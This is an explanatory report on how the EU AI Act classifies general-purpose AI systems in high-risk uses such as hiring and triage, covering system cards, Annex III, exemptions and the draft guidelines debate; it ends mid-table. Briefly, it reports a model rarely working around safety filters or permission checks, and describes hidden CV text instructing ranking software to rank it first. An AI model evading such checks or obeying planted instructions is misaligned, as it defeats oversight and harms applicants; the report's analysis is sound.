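# General-purpose AI in high-risk uses: what must be reviewed before deployment

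## What does it mean for a general-purpose AI system to be suitable for a high-risk use?

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. Large language models, which produce text and code in response to written instructions, are the usual example. A high-risk use is one that a law or policy singles out for extra duties because errors can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. In the European Union, such uses include choosing whom to interview for a job and sorting emergency patients by urgency. Developers now sell the same few models for nearly every kind of office work, so hospitals, employers, banks and public authorities have to decide whether a product is good enough for a purpose its makers may never have designed it for.

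A system is suitable for a use when the people responsible and the people affected can accept the kinds and number of errors it makes there, given the checks around it. Whether a system is suitable depends heavily on what counts as "the system" and "the use".

### Model, system and use

The same language model can be used in three different products. A software firm builds it into a word processor, where it drafts letters for the user to edit. A recruitment firm uses it to rank four hundred CVs against a job description. An ambulance service uses it to ask telephone callers about their symptoms and assign each call a priority. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output, are identical in all three products. Almost everything else differs, including the standing instructions, the records and tools the model can use, the filters on its input and output, and the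 person who acts on the result.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, makes the same division. In its published answers to questions about the Act, the European Commission cites a recital under which models are "essential components of AI systems" but become systems only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The Commission says AI agents, which take actions through other software, will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as systems. The use is separate from both, and it largely determines which of the Act's four risk levels a system falls into. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring as high-risk examples. A drafting assistant ordinarily falls into the lower levels, with at most a duty to disclose that AI is being used.

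One company often makes both a model and several systems built on it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable and Claude Mythos use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* markets the GPT-6.2 models as "A new standard for professional work". OpenAI also has a version of its chatbot for healthcare, and *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* announced "improved clinical answers" and agents that operate healthcare software, so the product a hospital buys includes much more than the model.

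### Roles, purposes and risk

Under the Act, the provider of a system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it under its own authority. The recruitment firm is therefore the provider of the ranking tool, even though it did not train the model. The laboratory that trained the model is the provider of that model. An employer who runs applicants through the tool is a deployer. An ambulance service that commissions its own triage line and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

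A system's intended purpose is the use its provider states in the instructions, marketing, terms and technical documents. A firm that sells a tool "for drafting" has stated a narrower purpose than one that advertises the same software for shortlisting candidates.

Three more terms come from safety engineering. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Harm is injury or damage, which under the AI Act includes damage to fundamental rights. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. On the triage line, a low priority for a caller who is having a heart attack is a hazard, and the death or disability that results when the ambulance comes late is the harm. Suppose the model underrates the urgency of one call in a hundred, or 1,000 calls out of 100,000. Without a nurse to review the calls, all 1,000 callers wait too long. If a nurse reviews every call and catches 90% of the errors, 100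 do. The nurse's review cuts the risk to a tenth, even though the model's accuracy is unchanged.

### What a developer's general safety claims cover

The leading laboratories publish a system card with each major model, describing their tests before release and the results. Each company also has a safety framework, which sets out in advance the dangerous capabilities it will test for and the safeguards it promises if it finds them. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

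Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than two hundred pages long and covers seven areas.

| Area | What Anthropic tested | One of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Help with chemical and biological weapons, automation of AI research, catastrophic misbehaviour | Could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon; falls short of replacing rare experts |
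| Cyber | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Strongest overall of any model the company had released |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | Harmful requests, child safety, self-harm, eating disorders, bias, elections | Undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models |
| Agentic safety | Malicious use of agents, resistance to hidden instructions in documents and web pages | The company's most robust model to date on an outside test of hidden instructions |
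| Alignment | Deception, overstepping of permissions, evasion of oversight | Rare cases of working around safety filters or permission checks, in under 0.01% of monitored outputs |
| Model welfare | The model's apparent attitude to its own circumstances | Broadly similar to earlier models |
| Capabilities | Benchmarks in coding, mathematics, science, office work, law and health | Ahead of its predecessors on most |

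Most of these tests examine either what a malicious person could do with the model or what the model might do against the wishes of the people running it. Other recent documents have much the same scope. The November card for the successor model covers the same subjects in the same order, judging by the walk-through in commentator Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The dangerous-capability chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

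Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its September card in-house. Outside testers add some independence, but they too assess general risks. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, tested Mythos 5.2 before release for its ability to automate AI research. METR was not paid and relied on access to the model and some information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. The thresholds are also not always clear to outsiders. Mowshowitz agreed that the new model had not crossed Anthropic's second biological threshold but complained that readers cannot tell what score would have crossed it.

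The September card has no section on fitness for a particular profession, and the closest it comes is a set of benchmark scores. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 66.7% on HealthBench, in which graders apply some 48,000 expert-written criteria to 5,000 patient conversations. The model scored 74.2% on a companion test of 525 conversations written by physicians. In a legal benchmark, the model has to produce the kind of document that a law firm partner might request from a junior colleague. The card refers readers to Anthropic's Usage Policy for the company's requirements on high-risk uses, but those requirements cover what customers must do and are not evidence that the model can do the work.

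A week after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added the caution that, in its alignment tests, "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI also notes that it chose its main safety test cases for their difficulty, so the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, and that it ran them without the safeguards that surround the model in its products. A product may therefore do better than the published figures, but it may also do worse if a customer's setting contains difficulties that OpenAI did not think to test.

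### Systemic risk: duties that attach to the model

The AI Act now requires some of this testing. It puts the most capable general-purpose models in a separate tier because of what it calls systemic risk, meaning EU-wide harm that arises from a model's exceptional capabilities and can spread through the many products that contain it. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than a certain amount of computation, which the original text set at 10^25 operations. The European Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can also be decisive. Providers must evaluate these models, including through simulated attacks, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

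The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text from 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. It focuses on weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation, which partly explains what system cards cover. A company that signs the safety part of the Code must write a Safety and Security Framework and organise itself to carry it out. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that a provider must assign: oversight of risk, ownership of risk, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who hold them need staff, money, information and computing power. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework that covers both the Code and California's frontier AI law.

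The systemic-risk duties apply to the laboratory and its model, whether the model is used in a word processor or an ambulance control room. The recruitment firm can infer from them that somebody has checked the model for help with nerve agents, but it can't infer whether the model ranks the best applicants near the top of the list. The duties for high-risk uses are separate and fall mainly on the provider of the system, who must manage its risks, keep logs, control data quality, arrange human oversight and give deployers instructions. The two sets of duties are connected, because the Act requires model providers to give technical documentation to firms that build on their models. But a laboratory can fulfil every systemic-risk duty before anyone has started on the duties for a particular use.

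### Why suitability depends on system, task, users and setting together

The system cards contain good evidence that a reviewer can learn rather little about how a system will behave from the name of its model. When a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead. In a test of 108 office and data tasks, each run three times, Anthropic found that this older model partly or fully completed 11 of the 324 runs, and that the filters ended another four outright. One of the filters is for detecting dangerous biology, so a medical product might have such handovers more often than most, and a clinic would then receive some of its answers from a model it had not chosen. Anthropic also warns that every model's scores on a benchmark of questions about office documents drop substantially when the system has to read the raw PDF files. This could affect systems that screen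 job applicants, since CVs commonly arrive as PDFs.

The task determines which score is relevant. On the legal benchmark, Fable 5.1 met an average of 90.81% of the grading criteria across 1,235 assignments, but met all of them in only 19.09% of assignments. The first figure suggests that the model would be useful to a lawyer who will spend an hour correcting the draft. The second is the relevant one if the document goes out unread, since about four documents in five lack something that an expert thought necessary. The same applies to the card's results on factual questions. The new model declines to answer less often than its predecessor, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower but within the margin of error. That change may suit somebody drafting a letter, but a triage line is probably better off with a system that passes the call to a human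 when the answer is doubtful.

Suitability also depends on whether the people involved can notice the system's errors. A nurse who uses the triage system as a prompt knows which questions to ask and can recognise a strange answer, but a frightened caller can do neither. The caller may also be speaking a second language, and Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of the model's output varies by language. Errors are also easier to notice in some products than in others. Someone using the tool to write a letter can see a bad sentence on the screen, but a recruiter who reads only the top twenty applications won't see the good applicant ranked 300th, and that applicant learns only of the rejection. In its case for regulation, the European Commission says that people often cannot find out why an AI system produced a decision, so it may be difficult to assess whether a hiring decision disadvantaged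 someone unfairly.

There is still a reasonable case for giving general evidence weight. Separate testing for every use is expensive, and a model that generally performs badly is a poor candidate for any use. Some general results also apply quite directly to specific uses. For example, a job applicant can hide white text in a CV that instructs the software to rank it first, a form of attack called indirect prompt injection. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of such attacks in its automated tests, up from 96.23%. That result is relevant to a recruitment firm, but the firm would still have to repeat the test with real CVs and its own CV-reading software, because those are the conditions its applicants will exploit.

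Product safety law handles questions like these through conformity assessment. Before selling a product, the manufacturer shows that it meets the legal requirements, and sometimes an independent body checks the work. The AI Act extends conformity assessment to high-risk AI systems, and the European Commission notes that a substantially modified system may need a new assessment.

However, the quality of an assessment depends on its evidence. The recruitment firm and the ambulance service need to know how often their system errs on their task, whom the errors affect, and whether anyone will notice them in time to prevent harm. A system card gives them a starting point for some of these questions but no information on the others. What must they know before deployment that the developer's general claims don't cover, and who is responsible for finding it out?

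## Which uses does the EU treat as high-risk?

Most of the EU AI Act's duties on testing and review apply only to high-risk systems, so who must test and review a system depends first on whether its use counts as high-risk. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because it is a product, or the safety-relevant part of a product, that EU law already subjects to outside checks. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, as with the ambulance service's triage line and the recruitment firm's ranking tool.

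Article 6 also required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that date and published a draft on 19 May, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) goes through the test clause by clause with dozens of examples. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. Still, the draft is the best available indication of how regulators will read Article 6.

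### Products and safety components

Annex I lists EU product laws, including those covering toys, lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, cars and aircraft. An AI system is high-risk if it is either a product covered by one of these laws or a safety component of one, and the law requires a third-party conformity assessment, meaning one that involves an outside body.

A system can be a safety component in two ways. The provider may intend it to prevent or reduce danger, as with a camera system that stops a factory robot when somebody walks into its work area. Or the system may have some other purpose but endanger people or property if it fails. The Commission's example is software that tunes the combustion in a household gas appliance to save fuel, which is a safety component if a fault could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. Software that learns a household's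 habits and schedules its heating is usually not a safety component, because a fault would only leave the home cold or raise the bill. By the same reasoning, the Commission counts software that times lift doors as a safety component, but not a music recommender in a toy.

The two tests need different evidence. A provider largely controls how its instructions and marketing describe a system's purpose, but the effects of a failure depend on the product's design. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the classification by describing its lift software as an efficiency feature.

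Some product laws allow a manufacturer to skip third-party assessment if it follows harmonised standards, the official European technical standards that give a presumption of compliance. The Commission considers the AI in such a product high-risk anyway, because the manufacturer's choice of procedure does not change the risk. An AI safety component in a toy can therefore be high-risk even if no outside body has examined the toy.

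In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended this part of the Act. Legislators had concluded that the definition of "safety component" was too unclear for providers to apply and risked making too many systems high-risk. Under the new definition, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. A new paragraph in Article 6 excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. The next paragraph makes an exception for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Under a third addition, products that need outside assessment only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference,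 no longer meet the second condition.

The new wording probably changes the classification of fewer products than one might expect, because the Commission had already interpreted the old definition in much the same way in its draft, which it wrote before the amendment passed. The gas burner and the lift doors are still safety components under the new text because of what happens when they fail.

The amendment moved the EU's machinery law from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which also contains the laws on cars and aircraft. AI in a Section B product can still be classed as high-risk, but the Act's own requirements do not apply to it directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. That law will then set the duties for the maker of the robot's camera system. For the products that remain in Section A, the Commission has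 until August 2027 to specify where existing product law protects people as well as the AI Act does, so that manufacturers can skip the Act's matching duties.

The European Parliament and Council also confirmed that a high-risk classification does not require a manufacturer to use an outside body where the product law offers a choice. But to use the standards-based alternative, the manufacturer must also apply standards or official specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

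### The eight areas of Annex III

The listed uses do not depend on product law. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act, reproduces Annex III in full. The annex lists one or more specific uses in each of eight areas. The list is exhaustive, so a system for hiring departments is high-risk only if it matches one of the hiring uses. With few exceptions, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and the provider must classify the system before it goes on the market.

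The table pairs a high-risk use in each area with a similar one that is not high-risk. The high-risk examples come from Annex III, except those for biometrics and employment, which come from the Commission's draft. The examples that are not high-risk come from the draft, except the last, which comes from Annex III.

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Matching a fugitive's recorded way of walking against CCTV from transport hubs | Comparing a traveller's face with the photo in their own passport |
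| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in running road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | Components that serve only cybersecurity |
| Education | Deciding whom a school or university admits | Sorting applications by the grade applied for (exempt) |
| Employment | Scoring and ranking job candidates | Advertising the company as a good place to work, with no vacancy attached |
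| Essential services | Assessing a person's creditworthiness | Assessing a company's creditworthiness from its accounts |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence for the police | An accounting firm's own checks for money laundering |
| Migration and borders | Helping officials to examine asylum applications | Scanning visa files and sorting the documents into fixed folders (exempt) |
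| Justice and democracy | Helping a judge to research and interpret the law | Organising the logistics of an election campaign |

The two entries marked "exempt" are on the list, but their providers can use an exemption in Article 6(3). The other entries in the right-hand column are not on the list.

A small change in what a system does or whom it serves can make it high-risk. The European Commission excludes the passport gate from the high-risk category because it only confirms that travellers are who they claim to be. If the gate also compared their faces with a criminal database, it would be high-risk because it would be identifying people remotely. The accounting firm's software is outside the law enforcement area because the firm is meeting its own legal duties. If the police delegated the same checks to the firm, the firm would be acting on their behalf and the software could fall within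 the area.

The law firm Freshfields finds that, in the examples, a system is generally high-risk where it materially influences decisions about individuals' rights or their access to opportunities or services. This is a useful rule of thumb, but the list in Annex III is narrower. For instance, it includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but has no entry for car insurance.

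The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a civil society group, thinks the Commission has defined several of the uses too narrowly. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* summarises the group's comments. CDT Europe wants the high-risk class to include formative assessment, meaning feedback given while a student is still learning, because it can influence results as much as a final exam. The text of the Act supports this argument well, since Annex III covers the evaluation of learning outcomes even when the results are used to steer a student's learning. The group also wants to include systems that administer tax credits, where these affect access to social support.

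CDT Europe also objects to suggestions that simple statistical methods, namely linear and logistic regression, should fall outside Annex III. Lenders and insurers can use these methods to score people, and CDT Europe argues that the effect on those people's rights can be as significant as that of more complex methods. Whether a formula counts as an "AI system" at all is a separate question that depends on the Act's general definition, which requires the system to infer how to produce its output.

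### The Article 6(3) exemption

A provider can take a system out of the high-risk class, even though it is on the list, if the system meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting documents to another format, sorting them into fixed categories or finding duplicates.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished report, and does not arrive at a materially different result.
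- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as odd grades from one teacher. It must not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing files or finding the legal provisions that a benefits officer will need.

This exemption applies only to the listed uses, so the makers of lifts and gas appliances cannot claim it. It also never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, finances, reliability or performance at work. The European Commission gives the example of software that looks for inconsistencies in a company's past hiring decisions. That could qualify as pattern detection, but if the software also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is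 profiling them and remains high-risk. Customs software that assesses a shipment's risk from its route and contents is not profiling, because it evaluates goods.

According to the Commission, a provider whose system meets one of the four conditions need not prove separately that the system poses no significant risk. But the Commission also wants providers to read the conditions narrowly, bearing in mind that an exempt system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision. CDT Europe wants a firmer rule, under which a system that materially influences a decision's outcome stays high-risk even if it appears to meet a condition.

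The disagreement matters most for clerical steps with large effects. One of the Commission's examples of a procedural task is software that spots incomplete forms and starts the process of returning them to the applicant. If it wrongly returned a complete visa application two days before a deadline, the applicant might miss the deadline even though the software had evaluated nothing about them. Under CDT Europe's rule, the provider would have to consider such cases before claiming the exemption, which seems reasonable.

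Providers decide whether they qualify without needing an authority's prior approval, but they must document their assessment before the system goes on the market. The Commission expects this document to describe the system's intended purpose and explain why the system is on the list, which condition it meets and why it does not profile anyone. National authorities can ask for the document, re-examine the classification and order corrections. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules.

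The provider must also register the exempt system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment kept this duty but shortened the entry. Providers still give their name and contact details, the system's name and purpose, the condition they rely on, and whether the system is on the market. They no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where they offer the system. An outsider can therefore learn that a CV tool's provider considers it "preparatory", but not why. The shorter entry makes it harder for journalists, researchers and job applicants to challenge a doubtful classification, though the European Parliament and Council described the change as a better balance that does not weaken protection. In law enforcement, migration and border control, the entries are not public and leave out the condition.

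### A worked example: summarising and ranking job applications

Suppose the recruitment firm also sells a tool that writes a short summary of each CV and leaves the choice to the recruiter.

Neither tool is part of a lift, a toy or any other product under Annex I, so the product rules do not apply. Annex III includes systems intended for recruitment or selection, "in particular" to analyse and filter applications and to evaluate candidates. The firm sells both tools to help recruiters analyse applications, so Annex III probably covers both. However, the European Commission says that software that only displays an unaltered employment history may fall outside Annex III.

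The ranking tool cannot be exempt because it uses personal data to predict how well each person would do the job, which is profiling. Even without the rule on profiling, it would fail all four conditions. The Commission says that a system that scores or ranks its input does more than a narrow procedural task, and that one that evaluates a specific case does more than prepare for the assessment. The recruitment firm therefore has to meet all the duties for high-risk systems.

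Whether the summariser is high-risk depends on what its summaries contain. If it only copies degrees, employers and dates into fixed fields, it resembles several of the Commission's exempt examples, such as software that puts degrees into standard categories or organises the contents of CVs in a searchable database. The firm can then document its reasoning and register the tool as exempt. If the tool writes "strong technical background, limited leadership potential", it is evaluating the candidate and is as clearly high-risk as the ranking tool.

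The product a firm is most likely to build with a language model is a borderline case. It uses the CV and job description to write a hundred words on the candidate's relevant experience, with no score and no adjectives. This requires selecting which experience is relevant. The Commission says that labelling material as "useful" or "less useful" for the human assessment is a value judgement, not a procedural task. It also treats any competence profile that affects who gets on the shortlist as high-risk. A recruiter with four hundred applications may well read only the summaries, so a candidate can miss out on an interview because a summary omitted a qualification. It is therefore safer to classify this product as high-risk.

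The firm could not avoid that result by selling the parts separately and having customers connect them. If the summariser feeds the ranking tool, the Commission assesses the two as one system, even if the summariser looks harmless on its own.

### Why adding a human reviewer does not change the class

The recruitment firm's system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision in every case. According to the Commission, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. In the Commission's own example, recruiters can review and override the recommendations of a tool that ranks applicants. The tool is still high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision and could push women or people with disabilities down the list.

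Under the draft, a provider can't take a system out of the high-risk class by promising human oversight. Freshfields counts this among the draft's most significant clarifications. Oversight is only one of the duties for high-risk systems, so a provider that could leave the class by promising it would escape all the others. What people do before and after the system runs can be relevant only as evidence that the system's task is procedural or preparatory, or that it improves work a person has already finished.

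CDT Europe agrees that human oversight should not exempt a system from the high-risk class but, according to CADE, objects that some of the Commission's examples suggest it can. The group wants the guidelines to put more weight on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. For example, a recruiter who is formally responsible for a shortlist may approve whatever the software produces.

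A provider could misread the European Commission's example of a tool that checks applicants' professional licences against official registers. The tool is exempt because its task is narrow, since it can only confirm a licence or fail to confirm it. But the Commission also mentions that staff follow up any problems by hand, and a provider in a hurry might conclude that this follow-up earns the exemption. Part of the difficulty comes from the Act itself, because its condition on pattern detection explicitly refers to "proper human review". The Commission's general rule is clear enough, and the Commission could meet much of the objection by stating in each example which feature of the task earns the exemption.

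### How reliably can providers classify their own systems?

The scheme relies on providers to apply these distinctions correctly, though they have a financial interest in concluding that their systems are not high-risk. The evidence on how well they can apply them is mostly indirect but not encouraging. Legislators concluded that providers could not tell from the original definition whether they were making a safety component.

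The draft guidelines contain some slips. The Commission exempts software that organises CVs on the grounds that this is a "narrow procedural" task, but cites the provision on preparatory tasks. A small lender would also have trouble reconciling two statements on credit scoring. The Commission says that self-employed people count as natural persons in their business dealings, which would bring their credit scores onto the high-risk list. It then says that scoring a business owner with no separate legal entity is not an evaluation of a natural person if the system uses only business data.

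Some of the distinctions are also fine enough that careful people could disagree about them. A searchable database of CVs is exempt, but a tool that searches CV databases for a recruiter's chosen criteria and returns a shortlist is high-risk. A recruiter who searches the exempt database for "five years' experience, fluent German" will also get a list of names, and candidates who aren't on it will probably not get a call.

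None of this gives an error rate. To measure one, independent reviewers would have to classify a sample of real systems and compare their results with the providers'. They could draw the sample from the database of exempt systems, but they would also need the providers' internal assessments, which only the authorities can demand. They would also have to look for listed systems that nobody has registered.

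### What the list leaves out, and how it can grow

Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to Annex III without new legislation if two conditions hold. The use must belong to one of the eight existing areas, and its risk must be at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission has to weigh eleven factors, which include:

- how widely people use such systems, and what harm has already occurred
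- how severe the harm could be, and whether it falls disproportionately on one group
- whether the people affected can opt out, and how much less power they have than the organisation using the system
- whether a person can override the system, and whether anyone can easily reverse the outcome
- the likely benefits, and the protection that other EU laws already give

Human control therefore has some influence on which uses are listed, but it does not remove an individual system from the list. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses significant risks, as long as overall protection does not fall.

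The Act's largest exemption is for systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a military targeting system needs no classification under Article 6. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and it places no deployer duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

Annex III also omits much of the advice that consumers get from chatbots. People ask general-purpose systems whether to accept a landlord's settlement offer or how to invest their savings, and may rely on the answers as they would on a professional's. The annex's entry on legal research covers courts and alternative dispute resolution, and its financial entries cover credit scores and insurance. Health advice is partly an exception, because software with a medical purpose can fall under the medical device laws in Annex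 I.

The hiring examples show that a tool's classification can depend on who uses it. If an employment agency uses software to suggest suitable vacancies to jobseekers, the European Commission classes the software as high-risk. If jobseekers use their own app to rank the same vacancies, the app is not on the high-risk list, because they control it and the employer never sees its recommendations. This distinction is defensible, since a jobseeker can ignore a bad app more easily than an agency's referral. But an app that steadily steered women towards lower-paid work could do similar damage, and the high-risk duties to test for such bias would not apply to it. The Commission could try to add job-search apps under the employment area. To add investment advice or any other use outside the eight areas, the Parliament and Council would have to change the Act.

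## When does a general-purpose system itself become high-risk?

EU classification depends on a system's stated use. Both of the recruitment firm's products have one, but a general chatbot has no single stated use. It can rank applicants as easily as it can draft a contract or plan a holiday, and its provider may never have mentioned job applications. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE, the intended purpose and risk class of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to identify.

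A general-purpose chatbot can become high-risk in two ways. Its provider may describe it so broadly that hiring counts as part of its purpose from the day it goes on sale. Or an employer may use a chatbot that was not high-risk to assess applicants, in which case the employer takes on a provider's duties. Who has to test the system on job applications depends on which case applies, and companies and the Commission disagree about how to distinguish the two.

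### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

In its draft guidelines, the European Commission wants providers to describe a system's intended purpose without ambiguity. Under paragraph 12, if a provider's documents present a system as broadly applicable and "do not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses", the Commission will deem its purpose to include high-risk uses, which makes the system high-risk. The Commission has in mind especially those uses that the system can feasibly perform and that a provider could reasonably foresee.

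A ban in the terms of service does not exclude a high-risk use if the provider's examples or product positioning promote it. The provider has to describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials. Under paragraph 12, a company that forbids use for recruitment in its terms has not excluded that use if its website features a retailer that shortlists staff with the product.

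In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper reads the paragraph as a presumption against broadly marketed systems. The firm says this may set a high bar, because many providers explicitly advertise their general-purpose products for human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. Its clients regularly ask about products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and the legal assistant Harvey.

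A provider whose chatbot was intended for every use in Annex III would need evidence on hiring, credit, exam marking, asylum files and much else before selling it. No company is likely to assemble all of that for one product. If the Commission keeps paragraph 12, the main effect will probably be that companies exclude some uses from their general products and sell separate products for the uses they want to support.

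### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Such misuse does not determine whether a system is high-risk. If a firm sells software for taking minutes and consistently describes it that way, a recruiter who uses it to compare candidates is misusing it, and this does not make the firm the provider of a high-risk system. Providers of systems that are already high-risk must, however, plan for foreseeable misuse.

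In its July 2026 consultation response, the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) argues that paragraph 12 blurs this distinction because the Commission uses foreseeability, which is part of the definition of misuse, to decide what a provider intended. It adds that uses evolve and nobody can list every hypothetical one in advance. It asks for sample wording, examples on both sides of the line, a self-assessment template and a checklist of the minimum information that defines a purpose.

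A provider can reconcile the two concepts by applying them in order, starting with its own documents. If the documents set a clear limit, a use beyond it is misuse, even if it was easy to foresee. If they set no limit, a recruiter who ranks candidates with an "assistant for any task" is using it as advertised. This is probably what the Commission means, but it has not said so, and a small software firm should not have to work it out. DIHK's request for sample wording is easy to meet, and meeting it would remove much of the uncertainty.

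### Has the Commission replaced a purpose test with a capability test?

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, makes the broader case against paragraph 12. BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026) argues that because a general-purpose system can serve many purposes, no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use. If the Commission treats as intended every use that the provider failed to prevent, the system's capabilities determine whether it is high-risk. BSA concludes that the Commission has turned the Act's purpose test into a capability test and erased the difference between general-purpose and high-risk systems. Borak's *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (2026), published when the consultation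 closed, reports that other business groups also worry that the draft sweeps in general-purpose AI.

BSA's summary omits a condition in paragraph 12, which covers systems that their providers present as broadly applicable without consistent limits. The sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses only elaborates on that case, so capability alone does not make a system high-risk. The Commission's standard concerns how a provider describes the limits, and it does not require anyone to prevent a use by technical means. A very capable chatbot whose provider credibly excludes hiring would therefore not be classed as high-risk on the basis of hiring.

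BSA has a stronger case for asking the Commission to delete the sentence itself. Nearly every office use of a modern chatbot is feasible and foreseeable, so the sentence does not distinguish one product from another. It mostly makes readers think capability matters more than it does. The Commission would lose little by deleting it, but BSA would also gain little, because the presumption against unlimited marketing would remain.

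The Act's text does not rule out the Commission's approach. Under Recital 85, general-purpose systems may be used as high-risk systems "by themselves" or as components of other high-risk systems, so legislators expected some overlap between the two categories. However, the recital concerns how people use such systems and does not settle whether the original seller or the customer is then the provider.

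Abel Dantas, who represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the AI Act Advisory Forum, defends the paragraph. The Forum advises the Commission and has roughly 180 members, including OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, Dantas calls the industry's argument a straw man because, he argues, a provider can stay out of the high-risk class by setting real limits. Providers already train their models to refuse requests for bomb-making or bioweapon instructions, so he thinks they cannot claim to be unable to block a use. He sees three honest options for a provider, which are to comply for the high-risk uses, treat the whole system as high-risk, or build a version that blocks those uses.

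Dantas is right that limits are possible, but the comparison with weapons is weaker than he suggests. A request for a nerve agent recipe is dangerous whoever sends it. A request to compare five CVs might come from an employer, a careers teacher preparing a class, or a jobseeker choosing between five drafts of their own. Only the employer's request is likely to be a high-risk use, but all three people might use the same words. A filter strict enough to stop the employer would also block many harmless requests, and a looser one would miss employers who phrase the task differently. Even for weapons, refusals are not perfectly reliable.

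He also reads more into the text than it contains, though in the opposite direction from BSA. Paragraph 12 mentions instructions, contracts and marketing but not refusals or filters. Under that wording, a provider that plainly excluded hiring in every document and never promoted it would have a good case that its system is not high-risk, even if the chatbot still ranked CVs on request. The draft does not cover a provider that does all this and then learns that thousands of customers are ranking applicants anyway. BSA says providers may lack a clear view of downstream uses. This is plausible for models that customers download and run themselves, but less so for chatbots that run on the provider's own servers, where companies already monitor traffic for abuse. The final guidelines should state whether a provider must act once it knows that an excluded use is widespread.

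### Would companies' usage policies count as limits?

BSA's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), submitted in July, argues that the Commission should take existing acceptable-use policies into account and give examples of limits that are consistent enough. It also proposes that a general-purpose system should not be high-risk if its provider clearly presents it as not specifically designed for high-risk uses. The request for examples is reasonable, but the proposed rule is much too generous, because an employer may still use a product "not specifically designed for hiring" to hire people.

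The policies of the large AI companies have a similar gap. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. These areas include employment, education, credit, insurance, migration and law enforcement, and overlap heavily with Annex III. Google's prohibited-use policy for generative AI of December 2024 similarly prohibits automated decisions made without human supervision that materially harm people's rights.

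Anthropic's more detailed Usage Policy of September 2025 lists CV screening and hiring tools among its high-risk uses and attaches two requirements to them. A qualified professional must review the output before it becomes final, and the customer must disclose that AI helped produce it. Anthropic limited these requirements to consumer-facing uses, so it is doubtful whether they cover a ranking that only an employer's own recruiters see.

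| Policy | Is hiring allowed? | Human review | Disclosure of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
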